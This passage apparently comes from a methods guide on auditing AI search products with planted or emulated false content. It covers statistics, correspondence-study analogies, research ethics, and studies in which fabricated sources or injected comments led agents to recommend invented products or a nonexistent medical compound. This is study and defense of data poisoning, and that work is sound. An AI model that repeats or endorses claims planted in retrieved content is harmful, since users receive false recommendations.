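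The rule still has a smaller bias. Day-to-day stability is noisy, so the first day on which all three systems pass is likely to be an unusually stable one, and the 82–86% agreement probably overstates how stable the systems are. Fixing the date beforehand, or averaging the last five days, would have avoided selecting a day for its stability. The success rate also describes pages that had been online for 25 days, so it is the wrong figure for an auditor interested in the first hours after a news event. The researchers disclose that they added the keyword and "newer discussions" questions after seeing early results, so readers can treat those findings as more exploratory than the main ones.

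### When nothing turns up

A result of zero also needs an interval. With no hits in *n* answers, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). The Chinese system DeepSeek cited none of the ten follow-up topics in 210 answers, which gives an upper limit of 1.8% if each answer counts as a separate observation. If each topic counts as one observation, the upper limit is 28% of topics. Neither limit explains why DeepSeek cited none of them. The posts may never have reached the index that DeepSeek searches.

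Null results may also go unpublished. Both university teams report their failures, but a journalist has little reason to write about a chatbot that ignored a page about hot dogs, and a marketing firm has little reason to publish a trick that failed. If only the successes appear, readers will overestimate how easy these systems are to influence, however carefully each auditor calculated the interval.

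Finding no significant difference between two systems doesn't show that they are alike, since the study may have been too small to detect one. In an equivalence test, the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to fit within the chosen limits.

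Guerra and colleagues ran such tests for the choice of system, the tone of the question and the presence of five writing features that guides to AI visibility recommend. All three tests passed with a limit of a twofold change in odds, and the researchers claim only to have ruled out large effects. A twofold change is still quite big, since doubling the odds would raise a 31% success rate to 47% and halving them would lower it to 18%. The researchers also compared each system with the average of all three systems, so two systems could both pass even if one had nearly twice the average odds and the other barely more than half, an almost fourfold difference.

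The writing features also passed with a stricter limit of 1.5 times the odds, but this result looks unreliable. It compares 46 topics whose pages had the features with 10 whose pages lacked them. Given the model's estimate of how much topics differ, the standard error should be at least 0.24 on the log-odds scale, but the published interval implies about 0.13. The interval is probably too narrow because the researchers fitted the model with a fast approximation, which tends to have this effect. They warn that the estimates can depend on this choice. With the larger standard error, the features would still pass the twofold test but fail the stricter one.

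### Comparing many things at once

Telling two rates apart takes more data than estimating either one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) gives the example of 200 questions about running gear put to OpenAI's search product. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%, with 95% intervals of roughly 5.5–12.5% and 4–8%, and Sielinski treats the result as a tie. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so it is better to test the difference directly. Here a direct test supports the same conclusion, because the 3.5-point difference is only about 1.7 standard errors.

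The risk of a false finding grows with the number of comparisons. Ten AI systems make 45 pairs, and if all ten were identical, about two pairs would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Chen and Koudas tested fourteen page features in three groups of pages, making 42 comparisons. They controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive findings that are false, and required each feature to pass four further checks. When they analyzed all the pages together, only two of the fourteen features met every requirement.

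Guerra and colleagues used the Holm correction when they tested six factors for an effect on success. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Hosting and the type of data void both remained significant.

The paper doesn't report a correction for multiple comparisons in its later analysis of warnings, but the published p-values are enough to calculate one. The four smallest are 0.003 for the type of data void (Holm limit 0.0083), 0.006 for tone (0.010), 0.010 for the choice of system (0.0125) and 0.045 for subject area (0.0167). The first three remain significant, including the finding that skeptical questions draw more warnings. The effect of subject area doesn't, so it would be premature to conclude that AI search is more cautious about planted legal claims.

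### More topics or more repeats

Spreading a fixed number of answers over more topics gives a more precise overall rate. The table divides the same 504 answers in different ways, using the Abu Dhabi ICC of 0.366 and success rate of 31%.

| Topics | Answers per topic | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 | 1 | 504 | 4 points |
| 168 | 3 | 291 | 5 points |
| 56 | 9 | 128 | 8 points |
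| 14 | 36 | 36 | 15 points |

No matter how many questions the auditor asks about a single topic, the answers provide no more information than 1/ICC (here, fewer than three) independent answers.

Topics cost more than answers, though. The Abu Dhabi study cost $1,080 in all, but the researchers say that the manual work of building believable, harmless topics made it hard to go far beyond 56. Each new topic also puts another false page on the web. If a topic costs *c* times as much as an answer, the most efficient number of answers per topic is

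√(c × (1 − ICC) / ICC)

If building a topic takes as much effort as collecting and scoring 20 answers, this comes to about six answers per topic, or about five with the somewhat higher ICC that the topic-by-topic results imply. The auditor should spread those answers over the days, products and wordings that the conclusion is supposed to cover, because asking the same question five times in one minute provides little evidence about answers on other days.

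Some auditors care about only one topic. A company may want to know, for example, how often ChatGPT repeats a particular false story about it. It can spend its whole budget on repeated queries because it has no other topics to sample, but the resulting rate applies only to that story.

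## What paired tests and algorithm audits in social science add

An auditor can't tell from a marker rate alone, however precise, whether the system would have treated a true page differently. Social scientists faced the same problem when measuring discrimination, and they solved much of it by planting their own material.

### One résumé, two names

In a correspondence study, researchers send out fictitious applications that differ in only one trait, then compare the replies. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 made-up résumés. They sent four résumés in response to most ads, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively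 white one. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience.

Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained testers to job interviews. Even after training, the two testers in a pair still differed, and because they knew what the study was about, they could have unintentionally produced the expected result. With written applications, researchers can send the same résumé under either name. An auditor who writes a true page and a false page by hand can bias the result as the testers could, because they can easily make the page they hope will succeed livelier than the other.

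The researchers also checked whether people associated the names with the intended race. They picked names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not to many of the people they asked. An auditor comparing "official-looking" pages with amateur ones could similarly ask people how official each page looks, since they may not share the auditor's view.

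For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They aimed for eight applications per job, in pairs with one Black and one white name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other characteristics.

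The study by Kline and colleagues is a closer model for an audit of AI search than Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured a labor market, whereas Kline and colleagues judged individual companies, much as someone testing ChatGPT and Gemini wants to judge particular products. They applied to up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that one biased manager couldn't decide a company's result. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. An audit of AI search could similarly test each product on many topics, so that no single topic decides its result.

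### What planted-page tests are missing

Most planted-page tests have no control arm, meaning a group of cases that gets a different treatment or none. A baseline check compares answers before and after publication, but the product and the rest of the web can change in between. Makosiewicz compared two rounds, but he added several pages between them, so nobody can tell which page changed the totals.

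Random assignment is also rare, and Liu and colleagues did not use it when they varied the number of articles per subject. It would have left the differences between subjects to chance, which a significance test can account for.

The third gap is the lack of a defined population, the full set of cases that the sample is supposed to represent. Bertrand and Mullainathan worked through the Sunday ads for four kinds of job in two newspapers, leaving out those that asked applicants to phone or come in person. Their result therefore applies to employers who hire through such ads, and they point out that many people find work through friends instead. Nobody has a comparable list of data voids. The 56 topics in the Abu Dhabi study by Guerra and colleagues are those left after the researchers' own screening and votes. Researchers could do better by randomly drawing real questions with poor search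 results from a query log, then inventing a harmless twin for each.

An audit can use a random sample and still measure the wrong thing. In *Detecting Discrimination*, the economist James Heckman (1998) objected that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, while the level in the market depends on the marginal firm, since applicants can often avoid the worst employers. Similarly, hardly anybody may ask about the average data void, so an auditor interested in harm would want to give more weight to topics that people search for.

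### When perfect matching still misleads

Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a harder objection in 1993, which *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains. An employer sees the résumé but has to guess at everything it leaves out. Suppose employers believe that two groups are equally good on average in these unseen qualities, but that one group varies more. If the résumés are weak, only applicants with exceptional unseen qualities are worth interviewing, and the more varied group has more of these applicants. It also has more applicants with very poor unseen qualities, who are the only ones worth rejecting if the résumés are strong. An unbiased employer would therefore seem to favor the more varied group in a study that used weak résumés and the other group in a study that used strong ones.

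In a simplified form of the model,

P(callback) = Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ)

Here *X* is the quality of the résumé, β is how much employers value that quality, and *c* is the threshold an applicant has to meet. σ is the spread of the unseen qualities. γ is the effect of belonging to a group, which is negative if employers discriminate against that group and zero if they don't. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a distance from the threshold into a probability.

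Suppose two groups both have γ = 0, but one has σ = 1 and the other has σ = 1.5. If every résumé is one unit below the bar, employers call back 16% of the first group and 25% of the second. If every résumé is one unit above it, they call back 84% and 75%. A study would find a nine-point gap favoring the second group in the first case and the first group in the second, although neither group faces a penalty. This is why Heckman wrote that audits "can find discrimination when none exists" and can also disguise it.

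Neumark's correction requires résumés of differing quality. Because the formula divides *X* by σ, a better résumé raises the callback rate less in a group with a wide spread of unseen qualities. Researchers can compare how strongly each group's callbacks respond to résumé quality to find the ratio of the two spreads, then use that ratio to estimate γ separately. The method assumes that employers value a given credential equally in both groups and that the unseen qualities are normally distributed.

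Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit the method because their résumés came in two quality levels. Better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neumark's correction raised the estimated penalty for a Black name from 3 percentage points to about 5 to 9, depending on the variables included. The corrected estimates are much less precise, with standard errors of about 4 points instead of less than 1. They also depend on interpreting the weak response to better résumés as a sign that unobserved qualifications vary more among Black applicants. If employers instead give Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, the method's main assumption fails.

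In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labor-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may come from the wider margins of error, so this doesn't prove that the original gaps were false, but it does mean that careful matching was not enough to establish how large they were.

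### The same problem with pages

Planted pages often differ in more than the feature the auditor wants to study. In the paperweight test, for example, the false stories differed from the company's FAQ in host and level of detail as well as in truth.

Heckman and Siegelman's objection applies even after an auditor has removed such differences on average, because a search product uses only pages that rank high enough for the question. Suppose the auditor is testing whether pages full of statistics get used more than plain ones, and statistics make a page match some questions very well and others badly, with no change on average. The statistics will appear to help on a weak new site, where only an excellent match ranks high enough, and to hurt on a well-established domain, where all but terrible matches do.

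The remedy is to plant each kind of page on hosts of at least two quality levels and report the results for each level separately. Neumark's formula is less useful here because it would assume that the systems or pages being compared benefit equally from a good host. The Abu Dhabi results suggest otherwise, since the established domain helped Gemini far more than it helped ChatGPT.

### Five kinds of algorithm audit

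In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed turning the audit study on internet platforms and described five ways to do it.

| Type | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains and reads the algorithm | Companies keep it secret, and code is hard to interpret without its data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their ordinary searches with permission | Memory is unreliable, and nothing is assigned at random |
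| Scraping audit | Sends repeated queries and records the results | Nothing is assigned at random, and the platform's terms may forbid it |
| Sock puppet audit | Uses programs that pose as users with chosen traits | It feeds false data into the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Cost |

Every kind of audit except the first is easy to find in AI search or its predecessors. Xu and colleagues ran a scraping audit when they collected AI Overviews for trending queries. Hannák and colleagues used sock puppets to measure personalization on Google. Wang and colleagues had 800 people paste prompts into their own accounts, which is close to a crowdsourced audit.

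A later guide with the same main title, by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system and drawing conclusions from its output. Their opening example is a study in which Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for more than 2,000 real names and found that ads were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. No single search could have revealed this difference. Metaxa and colleagues say an audit must be systematic and reach a conclusion about the system as a whole. Germain's hot-dog page was a demonstration that did not yet meet this standard.

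Their guidance covers nine choices, including which algorithm to study, when to collect the data, how to measure personalization and how to report the findings. They also warn that these systems change often and without notice, leaving no record of what people saw. A planted-content audit therefore needs dates and saved answers as much as any other audit does.

Planted content doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types. A scraping audit only queries the platform. A sock puppet audit changes what the platform stores about one invented user, and most of the effect is limited to that user. A planted page changes the stored material the system uses to answer everyone. Sandvig and colleagues left open how much false data a sock puppet audit could inject without disturbing the algorithm it was measuring, though they expected it to have little effect on large platforms. That expectation fails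 in a data void, where the planted page may be the only relevant source the system has.

### When one planted page affects another

Interference occurs when treating one case changes the result for another. Experimenters usually assume there is none, but it can occur in correspondence studies. If an employer has one interview slot left and gives it to Emily, Lakisha can't get it, and the gap between them looks larger than if they had applied to different employers.

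Planted pages can compete in the same way, which can make a slight preference look absolute. Suppose a system uses three pages per answer, and an auditor plants six on one topic, three with statistics and three without. If the system even slightly prefers statistics, the three pages with them may fill every slot, and the auditor would see 100% of the pages with statistics appear and 0% of those without. If the auditor had planted each page on a separate topic, all six might have appeared every time.

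Planted pages on the same domain can also affect each other. If a search company downgrades the domain because of one odd article, every other planted page there may disappear from answers. Using a separate domain for each page avoids this but costs more. The auditor can instead randomly assign whole domains to conditions, but the units of analysis are then domains rather than pages, for the reasons given under clustering.

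Interference that reaches real users is a harm as well as an error. A page about an invented supplement may show up when somebody asks about a real one with a similar name. The auditor's own questions can reveal this only if some of them are about related real topics and are asked both before and after publication.

### A design with three arms

A randomized planted-content audit could start with sets of three similar invented topics, such as three board games. The auditor writes actual rules for each game, so a page describing it can be entirely true. For each game, the auditor prepares two pages of equal length that differ in only one sentence. In the true version, that sentence gives an accurate but unguessable detail, such as the number of tiles. In the false version, it says the game won a prize that does not exist.

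After the auditor has written a true page and a false page for every game, a lottery assigns one game in each set to its true page, one to its false page and one to no page. Writing both versions before the draw keeps the auditor from favoring either. The auditor publishes all the pages on the same day on comparable hosts and asks the same questions about every game, including the ones with no page. If possible, whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which game got which treatment.

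The marker in the sentence that differs then allows two comparisons:

- rate with a true page − rate with no page = how readily the system picks up new content
- rate with a true page − rate with a false page = how much more cautious it is about the false claim

If a system like Claude repeats the true details but not the prizes, it has shown some judgment. If it repeats neither, it probably never retrieved the pages. The games without pages show how often the system guesses. They can also reveal interference, if the system starts answering questions about them with details from neighboring games.

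The false sentence has to contain something a careful reader could question. A page about a contest that took place can read exactly like a page about one that didn't, and no system could tell from the text which is which. A prize that no other site mentions at least gives the system something to check. The two sentences should also be equally worth repeating, because a prize is more newsworthy than a tile count. Having people summarize both pages in a pretest would help check this.

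Such a study would have to be large. If results varied between topics as much as they did in the Abu Dhabi study, 20 games per arm would leave a margin of error of about 21 percentage points on the difference between two arms. Cutting that to 10 points would take about 85 games per arm. Fewer would probably be enough, since some of the Abu Dhabi variation came from hosting, which this design holds constant, and matching the games would reduce the number further. But a dozen pages would still be too few to detect a small difference.

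The auditor should also register the plan in advance, as Kline and colleagues did in a public registry of economics experiments. The plan should fix the questions, the definition of a hit, the measurement day, the main comparisons and how to handle pages that never get indexed, so that nobody can choose these after seeing the answers. If search engines reject false pages more often than true ones, dropping the unindexed pages hides part of the effect. The main analysis should therefore keep every game in its assigned arm, with a separate analysis of the indexed pages.

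If the auditor registers the plan publicly in the usual way, a crawler might find it and index the markers. The auditor can instead publish only the plan's hash, a short code computed from the file, before the test and release the plan afterward. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

### Whether the usual defense of deception carries over

Correspondence studies deceive employers and take up their time without asking. Sandvig and colleagues note that audits waste the time of innocent people and usually set out to show that some participants are behaving immorally or even illegally, and that researchers often report no debriefing afterward. If recruiters spent one minute on each application in the study by Kline and colleagues, they would spend almost 1,400 hours in total, though less than eight minutes per vacancy.

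The usual defense of testing employers without their consent is that the public has a strong interest in knowing about discrimination, each employer bears only a small burden, and asking for consent would ruin the test. Sandvig and colleagues trace this argument to the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics that calls for weighing risks against benefits. Urman and colleagues (2024), writing about audits of online platforms, add that there is often no other reliable way to document discrimination, and that courts have accepted classic audit studies as legal.

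The defense has limits even in social science. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants a fabricated letter claiming that they had given him food poisoning. The dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of about two dozen restaurants sued for libel and emotional distress. The letter caused a kind of distress that an extra résumé doesn't. Sandvig and colleagues conclude that only an important question justifies this kind of deception.

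The public-interest part of the defense applies fairly well to planted pages, because many people rely on AI search and the companies reveal little about how it chooses its sources. But the argument weakens each time such a test is repeated, since a test with another invented champion adds little to what Germain already showed.

The argument that the burden is small is harder to apply to planted web pages. Each résumé goes to one employer, and the researcher knows in advance how many employers will receive one. Anyone can read a web page, and an AI product can repeat its claim to people who never see the page. A résumé study examines the employer's conduct, but these people are bystanders, and the public interest in holding Google to account doesn't give them a reason to accept being misled. The auditor also can't debrief them, because nobody knows who they are.

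Auditors also need to check each time whether there is no other way to learn the answer. A researcher can't find out how an employer treats Lakisha unless somebody applies under that name. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model treats a false page as true can sometimes give it the page privately. Publishing the falsehood is justified only for the part of the question that private testing can't answer. For most invented topics, the best defense of publishing is that almost nobody will come across the page, and the auditor has to make sure this stays true.

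## Testing without putting falsehoods on the live web

Auditors can learn much of what a planted-content audit measures without publishing anything false. A true page is enough to test whether a product indexes and retrieves new content. Auditors need false content mainly to test how the model uses a page it has retrieved, and they can often run that test in a closed environment.

### Changing the search results instead of the web

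In emulation, researchers alter search results before they reach the AI system. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, did this at Cornell Tech with deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with sources. These agents often draw on pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads, so a stranger could insert a recommendation. Posting fake comments on real threads would have tested this directly but misled readers.

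The researchers instead built GEOSTORM, a framework that sits between the agent and the search service. The agent runs its own searches and gets real Google results. If the results include a page the researchers have chosen, GEOSTORM adds a short invented recommendation to the text before passing it on. Otherwise it changes nothing. The agent therefore has to find the page itself, and the real page stays as it was. The recommended product or business is always fictitious, such as a restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca.

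They put 176 questions to three agents with public code, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The questions fell into 11 groups, on subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and canceling a subscription. These are the results with one altered page per group:

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented product, all runs | Reports naming it, only runs that retrieved the page |
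|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the altered text in 38–51% of reports. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the product when the agent had retrieved the page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named it. The invented name never appeared when the agent hadn't retrieved the page, so guessing can't explain the result.

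A second test shows why the two rates should be reported separately. The researchers asked Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements and tried to get it to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. It named the compound in 10% of reports, compared with 31% in the main test, mainly because it retrieved the altered text much less often. Among the runs that did retrieve the text, 46% named the compound, close to the earlier 51%.

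Publishing a recommendation for a fake medical compound on the live web would be unethical, but auditors can run such a test in emulation. This partly addresses the objection that results from harmless topics may not carry over to dangerous ones.

GEOSTORM still assumes that a planted comment would survive moderation and reach the search index. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often that happens, so even their overall rates don't account for comments that would be removed or never indexed.

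The researchers also could not run the full test on OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products, which retrieve pages on the companies' own servers, where outsiders can't intercept the results. The researchers say an outsider would have to publish planted content and wait for search engines to index it, which they consider unethical, so they could only count citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations and 0.4% (three) of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. Gemini may therefore have more opportunities to pick up planted text, but the counts don't show what either product would do with it.

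### Mentioning a claim and endorsing it

GEOSTORM counts any report that contains the invented name. A report saying that one anonymous comment recommends Sol Azteca, and that nothing else confirms the place exists, would count the same as a report telling the user to book a table. Endorsement is narrower because it requires the system to present the claim as something the user should believe or act on.

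In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured endorsement, meaning whether a model's answer recommended the product that fabricated sources promoted. They gave 13 models 44 tasks in health, finance, law and consumer technology, most of which led to a recommendation of a product or service. Each model did each task once with ordinary search results and six times with fabricated sources mixed in, with a different kind of manipulation each time. The tests ran in a closed environment, and another model judged the answers.

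Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the promoted product, and GPT-5.4 mini did in 0.8% of the manipulated cases. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 31.4%, and the average was 13.4%. Cheaper models tended to endorse it more often than more expensive models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did so in 12.5% of cases, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

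These rates apply only when a search retrieves fabricated sources, because the test environment was designed to always put them in the first search's results. The rates therefore don't estimate how often users get a bad recommendation. They also depend on the mix of manipulations tested. Gemini 3 Flash's rate ranged from 2% for some kinds to 73% for another, so a different mix would have given a very different overall rate.

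Claude's observed rate was zero. The upper limit on its true rate is 1.4% if each of the 264 manipulated cases counts separately, and 8% if each of the 44 tasks counts once.

An answer can move toward a false claim without endorsing it. The researchers scored how far each answer shifted from the same model's answer to the unmanipulated task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among answers that did not endorse the claim, about 6% shifted by at least 0.3. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the three kinds of manipulation that hardly ever worked produced such shifts in 2.6% of cases. The other three kinds produced them in 11% of cases, which is harder to attribute to ordinary variation.

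A model may also have a low endorsement rate because it rejects unfamiliar things in general. In a smaller test, the researchers asked which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a real program that runs AI agents. With no fabricated sources present, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases, while GPT-5.4 mini gave useful answers in all 10. When fabricated sources appeared, GPT-5.4 mini recommended a nonexistent add-on in all 10 cases, even though its endorsement rate in the main test was only 0.8%. An emulation needs true but unfamiliar claims as a control, just as a live audit does.

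The software around a model also affects its endorsement rate. When the researchers ran three of the models inside OpenClaw's default setup, the rate fell for DeepSeek V4 Flash (from 20.1% to 12.9%) and MiniMax M2.7 (from 17.4% to 13.6%), but rose for Gemini 3 Flash (from 31.4% to 34.1%). Developers therefore can't assume that a product built on one of these models will have the model's score.

### Giving a real product a private page

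Researchers can test commercial products more directly by asking about a page at an exact address. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues put harmless pages containing unguessable codes on their own servers. They asked about the pages through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google and through ten consumer apps, then compared the answers with their server logs. A correct code in an answer showed that the product had read the page. If the answer had a correct code but the logs contained no new request, the product had used a stored copy.

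This method finds faults in how AI systems read pages, which an ordinary audit could mistake for caution. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs read text that a page supplied only through JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. If a page returned an error on the first attempt, Anthropic's API kept reporting it as broken for as long as the researchers checked, up to about 11 hours after they had fixed it. An auditor who tries the address before the page is ready could therefore get a null result that has nothing to do with the page's claims.

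An auditor could use the same method with a false but harmless claim, posted on a page with an unguessable address and instructions to search engines not to index it. This would test the company's own model and software, which emulation usually can't do. But the user has already chosen the source, so the product doesn't have to find it or weigh it against others, and may just summarize the page as asked.

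Such a page isn't perfectly private, either. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs answered one customer's question from a copy fetched for another. In their tests, this happened only when the second customer asked about the same address, so an unguessable address gives good protection. Answers could also reflect the old version of a page for half an hour to more than a day after it changed, so deleting a false page doesn't immediately remove its claim from the product.

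### Observing content that is already online

Auditors can also study false or doubtful content that others have published. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish pro-Russian material in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods to get them into training data or search indexes.

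In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Only four used such a link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 cast doubt on the claim or connected it to disinformation, but about a third presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The researchers say that NewsGuard's figure counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

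All 34 links appeared in answers to ten narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Answers to the three broad questions, on well-covered subjects such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, contained none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than grooming does.

They are probably right that the chatbots cited these sites because they found little else. But a data void doesn't explain why somebody published the pages. A network that published in bulk to influence chatbots would also appear in their answers mainly on topics nobody else had written about. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, though they think the network's indiscriminate republishing makes this unlikely. The comparison is also weak because it relies on three broad questions.

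The false claims are even harder to trace. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers but never linked to the Pravda network. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on another site or guessed yes, since every prompt asked for a yes or no. The researchers had planted no markers in the network's stories, so they can't tell from the answers which of these happened.

Frequencies from observation depend heavily on which questions are asked and which sources are counted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and Russian state-attributed content appeared in 18% of answers, according to a summary in MediaConnect's *Talking Points*. This is compatible with the 8%, because the institute counted a broader set of sources and used different questions. Its researchers also suspect data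 voids, according to Euronews (2025).

Frequencies are more meaningful when they are measured with questions real people have asked. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) took 712 questions on politics, health and the environment that people had put to AI systems, and entered them into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and a detection program classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share ranged from about 7% of ChatGPT's sources to 28% of Copilot's.

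The 16% figure is probably too low. The detector made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it also missed 31% of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%. This correction is rough because nobody knows whether all 105 articles were AI-generated or whether they resemble the cited pages.

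Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that AI-generated text isn't necessarily inaccurate. Their audit also can't show why Copilot cites more of it. Copilot's index may contain more such pages, its ranking may favor them, or the searches it writes may lead to them.

Observation also can't show what would happen if AI-generated pages became much more common, and testing this on the live web would cause the damage being studied. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) used a closed simulation in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They collected ten real web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then gradually added AI-written pages designed to rank well. When AI-written pages made up two thirds of the total, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, but the accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

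### Comparing the methods

| | Realism | Control over causes | Reproducibility | Risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live planting | High: the product uses its own index, ranking and software | Moderate: the auditor controls the page, but not competing pages or product updates | Low: products change, and publishing the report spoils the topics | Real: anyone may find the page or receive its claim in an answer |
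| Emulation | Mixed: the model is real, but the index, ranking or surrounding software may differ from the product's | High: the auditor can change one thing and hold the rest still | High, if researchers save the search results and the same model stays available | None from the test itself, though the published method could help manipulators |
| Observation | High: real products cite real pages | Low: the pages differ in many ways at once | Moderate: others can recode saved answers but can't recreate that day's web | Very low: the auditor adds nothing to the web |

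Observation is the best of the three methods for estimating how often something happens to users, provided the auditor's questions resemble theirs, but it is poor at showing why it happens. Emulation can show that a particular piece of text caused a particular answer, and how often the text has that effect once the system has retrieved it. Live planting can show cause and effect in the actual product, but the resulting rate applies to questions about a made-up subject that hardly anyone besides the auditor will ask about.

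### When live planting is still necessary

An auditor should first observe which questions people ask and what kinds of pages the products already cite. The auditor should then use emulation to test how models handle false claims on those subjects, including claims too dangerous to publish. Publishing a live page may be justified only when neither method can answer the question, and even then a page containing only true claims may be enough.

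Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a commercial product would repeat a false claim from a new website (the numbers here are invented). The auditor publishes a true page about a new board game, and its details appear in 40% of the product's answers. In emulation, the closest available model repeats such details 80% of the time when given the page, but repeats false claims only 30% of the time. The product therefore probably retrieves the page for 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%, of the questions. The auditor would expect it to repeat a false claim in 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, of its answers.

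This estimate could be wrong because the product ranks false pages lower than true ones, or because its model handles the page differently from the model in the emulation. Publishing a false page on the live web would reveal such an error, though not always its cause. The auditor should publish one only if the error could change the report's conclusion. If the conclusion would be the same at 5% as at 25%, the false page isn't necessary.

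By this standard, the live study by Guerra and colleagues was partly necessary. Emulation with fixed search results could not have shown that Gemini favored the established domain while ChatGPT did not. But true pages could probably have shown most of this difference, because it concerns which pages the products retrieve. Measuring how often the products warned users did require false claims, though fewer false pages might have been enough.

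Zhang and colleagues are stricter and reject publishing any planted content. This is clearly right for their own subject, since fake recommendations in busy discussion threads would reach people looking for advice. Their position is less convincing for a false prize awarded to an invented board game, on a page that almost nobody will visit. In that case, the decision should depend on how much the auditor still needs to learn after the safer tests and who might come across the page.

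## Harm to readers and to the public record

An auditor who invents a name usually expects that nobody outside the audit will search for it. That doesn't protect readers if the planted page also answers a question they were already asking, as did the pages about bixonimania, a made-up eye condition.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, had the idea while teaching students about language models. Few of them understood how the models are built, and she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system", as Smithsonian magazine quotes her. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. The posts and papers described a condition supposedly linked to computer screens, with symptoms of sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

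The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the papers credited funding to the Galactic Triad and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise.

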